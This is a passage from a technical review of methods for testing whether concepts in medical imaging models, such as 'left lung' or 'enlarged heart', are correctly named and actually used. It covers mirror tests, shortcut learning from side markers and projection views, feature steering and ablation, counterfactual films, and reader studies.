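A language model that names concepts from images can confuse left and right, as annotator B did, or answer without using the image. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (*Your other Left!*, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and Janus Pro on 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans. Each question was about the relative position of two structures, such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. The team randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that knowing the usual anatomy would not help, and told the models to answer from the image. The correct answer to half of the questions was "yes", and all four models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

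The team then scored the answers to the left–right questions a second time, according to where the structures usually are in the body:

| Model | Correct for the image shown | Correct for usual anatomy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |

About three quarters of GPT-4o's answers matched the usual anatomy, but these answers often contradicted the image because the slices had been flipped or rotated. A model that answers this way would tend to place the liver to the right of the stomach whichever way the slice was turned.

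Adding visual markers helped only a little when the question still named the two structures. With letters, numbers or coloured dots placed on the structures, GPT-4o scored highest, at about 60%. When the question used only the markers, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored over 85% with letters and Pixtral over 75% with dots. These two models could compare positions, but the organs' names led them to answer from memory. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 had a more basic problem, since they also did poorly with markers on a blank white image.

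When Wolf and colleagues looked at each orientation separately, GPT-4o and Pixtral beat chance on unmarked slices only in the two orientations that put the patient's right on the right of the image. The models had therefore not learned to allow for the left-right reversal in ordinary radiological images. The images were CT slices, and all four models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do on chest films. The method still applies, and it requires images in which the usual anatomy gives the wrong answer.

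Telling a model about the display convention can change its judgements considerably. In *MedGround*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether a description fitted a marked region of an image. They noticed that it sometimes rejected correct descriptions because it mixed up left and right, so they added a reminder of the convention to its instructions.

| Descriptions | Accepted without the reminder | Accepted with the reminder |
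|---|---:|---:|
| All that depend on the side | 88.95% | 97.22% |
| Left | 86.87% | 96.18% |
| Right | 90.40% | 97.97% |

The reminder removed about three quarters of the rejections. But the table shows how often the judge accepted a description, which is different from how often it was right. A judge that accepted everything would score 100%. Even without the reminder, the judge accepted 89% of the descriptions, so it either applied the convention most of the time or often ignored the side. The team could find out which by adding a copy of each description with the side swapped. A judge that checks the side should accept the original and reject the copy.

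It is also unclear which images the judge saw. Zhang and colleagues call them chest X-rays, but none of the eight source collections they list contains any. The closest is a collection of chest CT scans, and radiologists display CT slices with the same left-right reversal.

### Mirrored films

Seen from the X-ray tube, the patient's right is on the right in a PA view and on the left in an AP view. To display both correctly, with the patient's right on the left, software has to mirror the PA image. Otherwise, the film looks as if the patient's organs are reversed.

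Automatic quality checks may miss a mirrored chest film. Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, trained a network to detect whether a chest film was upright, upside down or on its side. It was correct for more than 99.9% of films from a hospital that had supplied no training data. But none of the orientations was a mirror image, so a mirrored film could pass as upright.

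Many teams mirror films during training as a form of augmentation, which means altering training images to give the network more variety. The strongest setting in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) flips each image with a probability of one half. *Improved swin transformer-based thorax disease classification with optimal feature selection* describes flipping X-rays horizontally or vertically "regardless of the orientation". Flipping is common for many kinds of medical image, according to *MNet-10*, although it can produce images that would almost never occur in a clinic.

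A film labelled "pneumothorax" keeps that label when mirrored, so training on mirrored films teaches the network to treat the two sides alike. A concept in such a network may respond to both lungs. If it covers exactly both lungs, and they have equal areas, its intersection over union (IoU) with each lung is 0.5. Someone who compares the concept with only the left lung could mistake this score for a reasonable match.

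Flipping causes a further problem when the network also learns from text, because words such as "left" become wrong when the image is flipped. *SIGMA* (2026) found such words in about 5.7% of the instructions in collections of photographs paired with editing instructions. With half of the images flipped, about 2.9% of the training samples named the wrong side. The researchers solved this by not flipping images whose instructions mention a side. Radiology reports probably mention sides more often than photo-editing instructions do, so a model trained on flipped films with unchanged reports could learn to treat "left" and "right" as nearly interchangeable. A team should check whether a model was trained on flipped images before using "left" or "right" to name its concepts.

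### A mirror test

Developers of software that outlines organs on CT usually leave mirrored scans out of training because the software must distinguish the left kidney from the right. Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, examined what such software relies on. The test mirrors a scan, runs the software, mirrors the output back and compares it with the output for the original scan. It does not need a correct outline for reference, but it measures only agreement between the two outputs, not their accuracy.

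Rassekh tested TotalSegmentator, a widely used program that labels more than 100 structures, on 180 scans, and a second program, CADS, on 120 of the same scans. Both always labelled kidneys and lower lung lobes according to which side of the image they were on. This is not necessarily an error, since the kidney on the patient's left is the left kidney whatever it looks like. The results for unpaired organs are more worrying. The table gives TotalSegmentator's average Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the two outputs, across three collections of scans.

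| Organ | Dice score |
|---|---:|
| Spleen | 0.00 |
| Gallbladder | 0.00–0.01 |
| Liver | 0.36–0.40 |
| Heart | 0.90–0.91 |
| Spinal cord | 0.97 |

The program found organs near the middle of the body but none of the spleen. In one scan, both programs labelled the liver as spleen and the spleen as liver. By contrast, CADS missed 62% to 77% of the volume of the heart chambers but usually gave the correct label to the parts it found. A model can therefore rely on position for one structure and on appearance for another, so researchers would have to test each concept separately.

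The same procedure works for a "left lung" concept that has an activation map. Suppose the map marks 1,000 pixels, all on the left lung, in the original film. The researcher mirrors the film, computes a new map and mirrors that map back. If the new map marks 50 pixels on the left lung and 750 on the right, 94% of its marked pixels are on the right lung, so the concept mostly follows the position on the screen. The new map also marks 200 fewer pixels than the original, perhaps because the model has rarely seen a mirrored film.

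Mirroring the whole film also moves the printed marker, so a concept that responds to the lung beside the letter L would move in the same way as one that follows the anatomy. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to move the marker and the anatomy independently and replace any letter that mirroring has reversed. The table shows where on the screen the concept should be active in each case. On the original film, the left lung and the letter L are both on the screen's right.

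| Film | Concept follows the anatomy | Concept follows the screen position | Concept follows the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | right |
| Film and marker mirrored | left | right | left |
| Film mirrored, marker left in place | left | right | right |
| Film unchanged, marker moved across | right | right | left |

Researchers can also mirror a network's position information without changing the image. Transformers such as RAD-DINO receive position codes, numbers that indicate where each patch of the image is. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) mirrored only the left–right codes in models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families. This reversed 83% to 96% of the answers to selected left–right questions about photographs. As a control, mirroring the up–down codes changed only 8% to 16% of the answers to left–right questions. These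 models therefore relied mainly on the position codes to tell left from right. The same experiment on a chest X-ray model could show whether a "left lung" concept depends on the codes or on the shapes in the X-ray.

### Patients with reversed organs

In dextrocardia, the apex of the heart points to the patient's right. In situs inversus totalis, which Rassekh puts at about 1 in 10,000 people, the other organs of the chest and abdomen are also reversed. If people with situs inversus totalis have X-rays as often as everyone else, CheXmask contains about 66 films of them. A random test set of 3,000 films would most likely have none, so researchers need to search for these cases.

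A correctly displayed film of such a patient can look just like a mirrored film of an ordinary patient, but the correct names are different:

| | Ordinary patient, film mirrored | Situs inversus, film displayed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The heart's apex points to | the screen's left | the screen's left |
| The liver is at | the screen's lower right | the screen's lower right |
| The patient's left lung is on | the screen's left | the screen's right |

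A liver concept should move to the lower right of the image both when the film is mirrored and when the patient has situs inversus. For a "left lung" concept, the correct side differs between the two. A concept that responds to the lung beside the heart's apex would mark the left lung on the mirrored film but the right lung in the patient with situs inversus. A concept tied to the right side of the screen would be correct only for the patient with situs inversus. Neither represents "the patient's left lung" in every case, and "lung beside the heart's apex" would be a more accurate name for the first.

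The masks for these films need checking too. Software that relies on position may fail to outline a reversed liver, and Rassekh points out that it gives no warning when it fails. A correct liver concept would then score badly against a wrong mask. Mirrored scans only approximate situs inversus, because real patients may have further abnormalities, but the results are a good reason to have a person check the outlines. As a remedy, Rassekh proposes mirroring the training scans and swapping the labels of paired organs, but nobody has yet tested this on these programs.

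A correct diagnosis also does not prove that a model has recognised the reversal. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) includes an answer in which a model chose "situs inversus" from four options for a chest film. The model ruled out the other three, called the film normal and wrongly described the condition as common. It explained what situs inversus is but never pointed to a reversed heart in the image. It may have reached the answer by elimination.

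### Side markers

Only a reliable side marker can distinguish the two films in the table above. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* likewise explains that markers are required because the body is roughly symmetrical and some patients' organs are reversed. It cites the case of a premature baby with a pneumothorax who died after doctors opened the wrong side of the chest because the radiograph had no marker. It also cites a study that found correctly placed markers on only 32% of radiographs. The side recorded in an image's file is not always reliable either. Filice and Frantz (2019) checked these records for nine body parts in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* and found that people had entered some sides incorrectly.

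Radiologists need the marker, but a model can use it as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on COVID-19 patients' films taken from publications and websites, and on other patients' films from the NIH. The markers differed in style between the two sources. When the team swapped the markers between a COVID-19 film and a negative film, the marker typical of COVID-19 films raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

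The networks in this experiment used the marker to recognise where a film came from. A concept whose top films all show an "R" might therefore represent one hospital's lettering rather than the side. A researcher can test this by changing the letter and its style separately. A concept that represents the side should respond when the letter changes, and one that represents the hospital should respond when the style changes. Covering the marker removes both cues, and Mitsuyama and colleagues blacked out a 48-pixel border in one of their tests for this purpose.

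### Why the heart looks larger on an AP film

How much the spreading beam enlarges an organ's shadow depends on the distances involved. If the tube is a distance D from the detector, and the organ is a distance d from the detector, then

width of shadow = width of organ × D / (D − d).

The heart is farther from the detector in an AP view than in a PA view, so its shadow is wider. When the patient is in bed, the X-ray tube is often also closer, which enlarges the shadow further.

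Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest inside the ribs. A heart with a ratio above 0.5 usually counts as enlarged. Radiologists measure the ratio on a PA film (*Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020). Suppose a patient's heart is 14 cm wide and the chest is 28 cm wide. The widest part of the chest is 13 cm from the detector in both views, but the heart is 10 cm from it in the PA view and 16 cm in the AP view.

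| View | Tube to detector | Heart's shadow | Chest's shadow | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PA | 180 cm | 14.8 cm | 30.2 cm | 0.49 |
| AP | 180 cm | 15.4 cm | 30.2 cm | 0.51 |
| AP at the bedside | 100 cm | 16.7 cm | 32.2 cm | 0.52 |

The same heart looks normal in size on the PA film and enlarged on both AP films. A concept called "large heart" could therefore respond to the heart's true size, the size of its shadow, or other signs of an AP film.

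Suppose a concept is active on every AP film and never on a PA film. A researcher tests it on 100 films of each kind and finds 20 enlarged hearts on the PA films and 70 on the AP films. Over all 200 films, the concept separates enlarged hearts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.75, which would support the name "large heart". Within each view its AUROC is 0.5, because its activation never changes.

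Researchers can compare the activation in each view with the cardiothoracic ratio instead of a yes-or-no label. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the feasibility of explainable computer-aided detection of cardiomegaly*, calculated the ratio automatically from heart and lung masks on 1,000 PA films. Their two methods had average errors of 0.023 and 0.024, about the same as the difference between the PA and bedside films in the example. When disease hid the border of the heart, the error rose to almost 0.06. The automatic ratio is therefore accurate enough to compare groups of films, but not to decide whether one borderline heart is enlarged.

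A more direct test is to compare a PA and an AP film of the same patient, taken a short time apart. The heart hardly changes between them, so a concept that represents its true size should have nearly the same activation on both. Films simulated from a CT scan could also work, but only if the simulated beam spreads out. RadGenome-Anatomy uses parallel rays, so its PA and AP images would be identical once both follow the display convention.

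### Both lungs on a lateral film

Because the lungs overlap in a lateral view, most of the left lung's pixels also belong to the right lung. If each lung covers 2,000 pixels and they share 1,700, the IoU between them is 1,700/2,300 = 0.74. A concept that marks the left lung perfectly would then have an IoU of 1 with the left lung and 0.74 with the right. A concept with a slightly inaccurate outline could easily match the wrong lung better.

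On lateral films, the left and right of the screen correspond to the front and back of the patient, so the display convention for frontal films does not apply. This makes lateral films useful for finding concepts tied to screen position. A concept that always marks the right of the screen will match the left lung on frontal films, but on lateral films it will mark the patient's front or back, depending on which way the patient faces.

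### Concepts that encode the view

Collections of chest films differ widely in their mix of views. In the subsets Mitsuyama and colleagues used for training, 85% of CheXpert's frontal films were AP, compared with 16% of PadChest's. Lateral films made up 14% of the CheXpert subset and 31% of the PadChest subset.

If a researcher fits a concept vector for an enlarged heart using CheXpert films with the finding and PadChest films without it, the vector will partly represent the AP view. The same happens within one collection of mixed views if sicker patients' films are more often AP. The researcher can avoid this by using the same proportion of each view in the films with and without the finding. Sparse autoencoders do not use labelled groups, so the researcher has to check the views afterwards, for example by finding which films most activate a feature among the PA films alone.

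Networks recognise the view easily. Mitsuyama and colleagues trained one that distinguished PA, AP and lateral films with 98.5% accuracy at a new hospital. It sometimes mistook PA films with a large heart for AP films, and AP films with a small heart for PA films. It also confused some PA films of patients with a strongly curved spine with lateral films. A concept named "AP view" may therefore partly represent heart size, and a concept named "large heart" may partly represent the view.

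Testing at another hospital may not expose a shortcut based on the view. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise the view on films from new sources, so the shortcut could keep working there. Researchers need to report results for each view separately. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for their opposite-label flip rate, which measures how strongly a model's answers depend on the image. The rate was 58.3% on PA films and 50.9% on AP films for the general-purpose model Gemma-4-26B, and 66.3% and 56.3% for a network that processes only images.

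The recorded view can also be wrong. In the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues, two radiologists reviewed the 87,510 films from the new hospital and corrected the view for 3.3% of them. If a concept appears to respond to a few PA films as though they were AP, a researcher should look at those films before concluding that the concept represents something other than the view.

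## Testing whether the model uses the concept

A concept can have the right name and follow the right organ on every film without affecting the diagnosis. Suppose a model describes each film with two numbers, one for heart size and one for consolidation, and computes its pneumonia score as

score = 0 × heart size + 2 × consolidation.

A film with a heart size of 3 and a consolidation of 1 gets a pneumonia score of 2, and would get the same score if the heart size were 0 or 10. The model represents heart size but doesn't use it to diagnose pneumonia. It might still use heart size to diagnose heart failure, so anyone who claims that a model uses a concept has to specify the output.

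Ordinary films may not reveal that the model does not use the heart concept to compute its pneumonia score. If patients with large hearts also tend to have more consolidation, the concept's activation rises with the score even though the model multiplies that activation by zero. Changing the concept alone would show that the score does not depend on it, but it is hard to change the concept without changing something else, either in the model's vectors or in the image.

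### Steering MAIRA-2

Steering adds a multiple of a concept's direction w to a model's internal vector h:

h′ = h + αw.

Bouzid and colleagues used the features they had named to steer MAIRA-2, the report-writing model. Each time the model produced the next piece of text, they added a feature's direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the vector of every word and image patch in the model's middle layer. A positive α should strengthen the concept in the report, and a negative α should weaken it. They tried strengths from 1 to 100 and settled on 10 and −10, which changed the reports noticeably without making them too unusual. GPT-4o then compared each steered report with the original and scored how much the named concept had changed and how much everything else had changed.

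To test the best case, the team started with features whose names had scored above 0.85, added some frequently active ones by hand because these had steered well in early trials, and removed features that could not affect the report's wording. This left 67 features, each tested on 7,906 examinations. Even for the best of them, only 11.3% of reports showed the intended change and no other. About 35% of reports did not change, and side effects were more common than intended effects.

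For a feature named "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies", the description of fluid around the lung changed in 27.4% of the reports along with something else. A feature about notifying doctors by telephone did worse. In one example, the steered report did not mention a telephone call but added a pneumothorax on the right and fluid on the left.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, strengthening that concept should change nothing. If the original report says only that nothing has changed and the steered one describes the film in detail, GPT-4o counts many side effects. The scoring does not explain the pneumothorax in the telephone example, but overlapping directions might. In the earlier example with two neurons, adding one unit of the pacemaker direction also lowers the dot product with the enlarged-heart direction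 by 0.6. Bouzid and colleagues also suggest that the features may be poorly separated, or that MAIRA-2 does not represent some concepts as straight directions.

A feature's naming score was not strongly associated with how well it steered. Nearly all the steered features had high naming scores, which could hide an association, but the result does show that a feature with a high naming score won't necessarily steer well. How often a feature was active was a better predictor of the intended effect (rank correlation 0.40 across 50 features). Features that steered well with a positive α also tended to steer well with a negative one (correlation 0.90 across all 67 features).

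Adding a direction shows that a model can respond to a concept at a strength the researcher chose, but not that it relies on the concept when it reads an ordinary film. Removing the concept from films on which it is already active tests that reliance more closely.

### Choosing features by their effect

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, removed features in this way from three report-writing models: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They selected features by their effect on errors and looked at what the features represented afterwards:

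1. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on several layers of each model.
2. In each of four layers, they kept about 500 features whose average activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few.
3. They set each of these features to zero, one at a time, and had the model rewrite its reports on 100 films.
4. If errors fell, they put the feature on a list to suppress. If errors rose, they put it on a list to boost.

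When the model wrote new reports, they set the suppressed features to zero and doubled the boosted ones. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a vector perfectly, so replacing the model's vector with the edited reconstruction would add an error unrelated to the edit. They avoided this by adding only the difference between two reconstructions:

h′ = h + α(decode(z′) − decode(z)),

where z holds the original activations and z′ the edited ones. The reconstruction error is the same in both terms and cancels out. When they replaced the vector instead, the reports deteriorated sharply once α reached 0.25.

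A composite of four automatic report scores rose from 31.5 to 33.2 for RadVLM, from 33.3 to 35.7 for LLaVA-Rad and from 25.0 to 29.2 for CheXOne. The features therefore do affect the reports. Whether the reports improved is less clear. GREEN, a language model that compares each report with the radiologist's, counted these clinically significant errors for RadVLM on 3,314 test films:

| Error | Before | After | Change |
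|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding missing from the report | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

RadVLM made more errors in total, yet its GREEN score rose from 27.7% to 28.8%. The score is the number of correct findings divided by the sum of correct findings and errors. A report with 3 correct findings and 8 errors scores 3/11 = 0.27. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has 4 correct findings and 9 errors, and its score rises to 4/13 = 0.31. At a score of 0.277, recovering one finding raises the score even if steering also adds up to three false ones, which a hospital might not accept.

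Some of the "false" findings may be visible on the film, since radiologists leave findings out of their reports. The balance between missing and false findings also depends on the data. With the same settings on IU-Xray, another public collection, missing findings fell by 850 and total errors by 713.

Several of the influential features respond to wording rather than anatomy. One was active mainly on repeated phrases near the end of a report, and two others on stock sentences for normal films. These features do affect the text, but that isn't evidence that the model uses a particular visual pattern.

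Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the models by which types of error their top features influenced. The boosted features overlapped by 65% to 75% between models, and the suppressed ones by 41% to 58%. They conclude that the models produce good reports in shared ways but produce errors in their own ways. However, much of the overlap in boosted features could come from the general harm of disturbing a working model. In one layer of RadVLM, zeroing any of 494 of the 500 candidates increased false findings. A comparison with random features of similar size and frequency would help test this explanation.

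### Changing the image

Counterfactual films test a concept by changing the image and leaving the model alone. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* assessed features from its SAE-Rad system with generated films, using three criteria:

- Effectiveness: changing the feature changes the film in the expected way.
- Composability: the change affects only the targeted feature.
- Reversibility: the same feature can add the pattern and take it away again.

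The team used its diffusion model to generate two 128 × 128 pixel X-rays, one with a single feature's activation set to 15 and the other with that activation set to zero. It published such examples for only two of the 49,152 features, pacemaker and enlarged heart. It found both by looking through the X-rays that activated features most strongly, and it judged the generated images by eye. The examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

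Part of the reversibility requirement is also easy to meet, because raising a feature from zero to 15 and then lowering it back to zero restores the original activations by arithmetic. A harder test would be to run the generated film back through RAD-DINO and the sparse autoencoder, then check that the pacemaker feature is active and the other features have nearly the same activations as before.

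The generated films show what the diffusion model draws when the feature changes. This is evidence about what the feature means, but it doesn't test a diagnosis. To find out whether a pneumonia classifier uses the feature, the researcher would have to run the classifier on the films from before and after the change and compare its scores.

Even then, a rise in the score would be hard to interpret if the generator had enlarged the heart while adding a pacemaker.

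### Checking the anatomy of generated films

One precaution is to measure the anatomy of the generated films. Gholipour Picha, Al Chanti and Caplier (2025), in *VICCA*, did this for a system that checks reports by generating a film from their text. They trained a detector on the Chest ImaGenome boxes to find 36 anatomical regions. The detector's boxes had an IoU with the reference boxes of 76% on real test films and 68% on generated films. The generator therefore kept most structures in about the right place, and small shifts of the whole image explain some of the difference in IoU.

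The check is too coarse to catch many unwanted changes. If a generator widens a heart from 14 cm to 16 cm without changing its height, the old and new boxes still have an IoU of 14/16 = 0.88. A radiologist would consider the widening large, but it is small compared with the detector's own errors. Measuring the widths of the heart and chest on both films would detect it better.

The generator in VICCA also receives a mask of the lungs from the original film, which helps keep them in place but can carry information about disease. In one example, the patient's right lung was completely opaque. The generator was given an unrelated report that did not mention this, but it still produced an opaque lung. Gholipour Picha and colleagues regard this as a sign that the generator preserves anatomy well. It would be a problem for a counterfactual test, because an instruction to remove the opacity might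 fail for the same reason.

A researcher can separate the edit's effect from the generator's by also scoring a copy of the original film that the generator has redrawn without the edit. If the classifier's score is 0.40 on the original, 0.55 on the redrawn copy and 0.60 on the film with an added pacemaker, the pacemaker accounts for at most 0.05 of the increase. A researcher who compared only the original and the edited film would attribute the full 0.20 to the pacemaker.

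### Replacing the whole film

Swapping in another patient's film doesn't require the generator. Lotfinia and colleagues swapped the film but kept the question the same, to test whether eight AI systems need the image when asked, for example, whether it shows pneumonia. Two of the systems were language models that received no image, and another was a simple classifier built on RAD-DINO's vectors.

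One of these text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% of 2,548 questions correctly, a higher score than those of two systems that received the film. On a subset in which every film showed the finding, it reached 91.8% because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. On questions about whether a finding was present, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on films with and without the finding) was 49.4%. A model can therefore score well on a set of questions without using the film.

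For each question a system answered correctly, the team swapped the film twice. The answer should stay the same when the new film has the same label for the finding, and change when it has the opposite label.

| System | Changed with the same label | Changed with the opposite label | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier on RAD-DINO | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
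| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's difference is slightly smaller than the two rates imply because it covers only questions that Gemma answered under both swaps.)

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but it did so almost as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so it was responding to something other than the finding. The first four systems did use the image, but when the correct answer changed, they still repeated about half of the answers that had been correct before.

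A system with a large difference may still rely on a shortcut, such as a chest drain, because films with opposite labels for pneumothorax also tend to differ in whether they show one. When the team used only replacements with the same view as the original, the difference for the four systems that used the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, so the view does not explain the whole effect. Matching the films for devices and other diseases would help rule out other shortcuts.

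### Hiding a region

To find out which part of the X-ray matters, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box that marks the finding in MS-CXR. As a control, they blacked out an equal-sized box elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

| System | Correct answers changed, finding hidden | Correct answers changed, other region hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
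| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Classifier on RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

In every case, hiding the finding with a black box had more effect than hiding another region, but most answers did not change. Many of the radiologists' answers were also unchanged by the same black boxes, so this does not mean that most answers were unfounded.

When a box covered the heart, Gemma changed 48.0% of its correct answers about an enlarged heart, but the RAD-DINO classifier changed only 1.0%. The classifier may have relied on cues outside the box, such as a pacemaker or an AP view, or on the width of the box itself, which matches the width of the heart. Using a box of the same size for every patient would remove the width cue.

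The black boxes in the hiding test are also unlike anything in a hospital's films, and systems react to strange images in different ways. Given pure noise, the RAD-DINO classifier output "present" for the finding 76.6% of the time, while the multimodal systems that used the image answered "absent" whenever they gave an answer. The correct answer was "yes" for every film in the hiding test, so a bias toward "yes" on strange images lowers the number of changed answers, and a bias toward "no" raises it. The control box only partly corrects for this.

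### MedFocus

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, developed a method called MedFocus that hides anatomical structures and reports which one mattered most. It transfers 11 regions, such as the heart's outline and each lung, from a reference film to the new film, and refines them with a segmentation model. It then blacks out the box around each region in turn, and also some combinations, such as both lungs. For each region c, it adds up how much the probability of the original answer drops:

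Δ_c = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | original film) − log p(yₜ | film with c hidden)),

where yₜ is the t-th piece of the answer's text, given the question and the text before it.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9. Hiding the heart lowers this to 0.3, and hiding the right lung lowers it to 0.8. Δ is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 for the heart and ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 for the lung, so MedFocus selects the heart. If hiding each region in turn never lowers the probability below 75% of its original value, MedFocus returns the whole film to indicate that no single structure was decisive.

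To evaluate the method, Xiong and colleagues needed films for which they knew where a model's evidence was. They asked six models about findings that radiologists or datasets had marked with boxes, and kept a question only if the answer met these conditions:

1. The model answered correctly on the original film.
2. It changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box.
3. It kept its answer when the editor changed the area outside the box.

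Only 1.4% to 20.3% of questions passed, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model had to explain its reasoning. On ImaGenome films, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of questions correctly without explaining its reasoning, but only 3.0% also met the other two conditions. Every film showed the finding in question, so a model that always said "yes" would answer every question correctly, but none would pass.

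These shares do not directly estimate how often a model uses the right evidence, because a question also fails if the editor does not fully remove the disease or if the box covers only part of it. Xiong and colleagues point out that a question may also fail when the evidence is spread over the film, as with the width of the heart relative to the chest.

On the questions that passed, they compared MedFocus with 11 existing methods of locating a model's evidence. MedFocus had an average IoU of 37.9% with the boxes. Three of the existing methods reached 25% to 26% after the team tuned their thresholds. The advantage varied a lot between datasets:

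| Dataset | MedFocus | Best existing method | Nearly the whole film |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImaGenome | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| PadChest-GR | 33.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| VinDr-CXR | 14.9% | 13.6% | 7.7% |

The last column shows results for gradient-weighted attention, which marked almost the entire film. On two of the datasets, no existing method did better than that, but MedFocus did. ImaGenome favours MedFocus because both use boxes that outline anatomical regions. VinDr-CXR's boxes mark smaller lesions, so MedFocus has little advantage there because it can return only whole structures.

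MedFocus finds a structure that the answer depends on, but it does not examine the model's learned concepts. A researcher could test whether a concept links the structure to the answer by hiding the structure and then restoring the concept's original activation. Suppose hiding the heart lowers a model's heart-failure score from 0.80 to 0.50, and restoring the "enlarged heart" concept raises it to 0.75. The concept then accounts for 0.25 of the 0.30 drop. Lotfinia and colleagues describe this kind of analysis, which traces an effect through the model's internals, as a natural next step for their systems.

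### Finding shortcuts

The same tests can expose a concept that the model should not use. Visual concept ranking, a method from February 2026, orders visual concepts by their importance to a multimodal model's answers. On chest X-rays, it found a "wiring" concept that tracked support devices. The model may use the wires as evidence of disease. Neither a radiologist's approval of the name nor an overlap score would reveal this problem, because the name is accurate and the devices are in the image.

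A concept's high rank is a reason to test it, but does not prove that the model uses the concept. Suppose a model detects pneumothorax on 90 of 100 films with a chest drain and on 40 of 100 films without one. The model may be using the drain as a shortcut, or patients with drains may have larger pneumothoraces that are easier to see. If the researcher erases the drains and the model detects only 50 of the first 100, the drains were responsible for 40 detections. The remaining difference of 10 detections could come from the disease. Adding drains to healthy films would show whether a drain is enough to produce a false alarm.

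Wires, drains and side markers suit this test because they are separate objects that an editor can erase or move, as DeGrave and colleagues did with markers. Atelectasis, the confounder that CLEAR exposed, is harder to test this way because removing it means redrawing part of the lung, which may also change the heart's border. For such findings, comparing real patients who have one condition without the other is often safer than editing.

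### Tests with a known answer

On real films, nobody knows for certain which concepts a model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a test's result is right. Artificial images help because researchers decide what determines the label. FunnyNodules, a dataset from November 2025, contains abstract shapes that resemble lung nodules. Researchers can set properties such as roundness and edge sharpness, and choose the rule that turns these properties into a diagnosis.

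Suppose the rule is that nodules with spiky edges are malignant, and size is irrelevant. If all the spiky nodules in the training set are also large and all the smooth ones are small, a model can learn either property. The two possible models agree on the familiar nodules and disagree on the others:

| Nodule | Correct label | Model that uses the edge | Model that uses size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, spiky | malignant | malignant | malignant |
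| Small, smooth | benign | benign | benign |
| Large, smooth | benign | benign | malignant |
| Small, spiky | malignant | malignant | benign |

So a researcher who knows the rule for the labels still has to show the model all four kinds of nodule to find out what it learned. In this example, a model that used size would be right on every nodule like those in its training set and wrong on every other one.

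Once a researcher knows that a model uses the edge, they can use that model to check the other tests. The model may still represent size without using it, as with the heart in the pneumonia example. Steering its edge concept should change the diagnosis, and steering its size concept should not. If steering size also changes the diagnosis, either the two directions overlap or the steering is too strong, and the same procedure would probably wrongly identify unused concepts as used on real films. Passing this check would tell the researcher less about real films than failing it, because a drawn nodule has no ribs, heart or wires lying across it.

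## What clinicians gain from concept explanations

A correct explanation of a concept the model really uses may not improve a radiologist's diagnosis, and may even make it worse. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians read images with and without explanations. These studies measure clinicians' performance, such as their diagnostic accuracy, their confidence, or how many of the model's errors they catch, while a naming study only tests whether a radiologist can tell what a concept represents. Editing a system's reports, as a radiologist did for SAE-Rad, measures the quality of the text but not what a reader gains from it.

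### What a reader study has to compare

Suppose a model classifies each of 100 films as showing pneumonia or not, and is right on 80 of them. A radiologist either accepts each classification or reverses it.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Radiologist's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% |

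With the explanations, the radiologist is more accurate overall but catches only two of the model's errors instead of six. If the model were right on only 60 films and the radiologist behaved the same way, the explanations would lower the radiologist's accuracy from 66% to 62.5%. Reader studies therefore need to report results separately for correct and wrong predictions.

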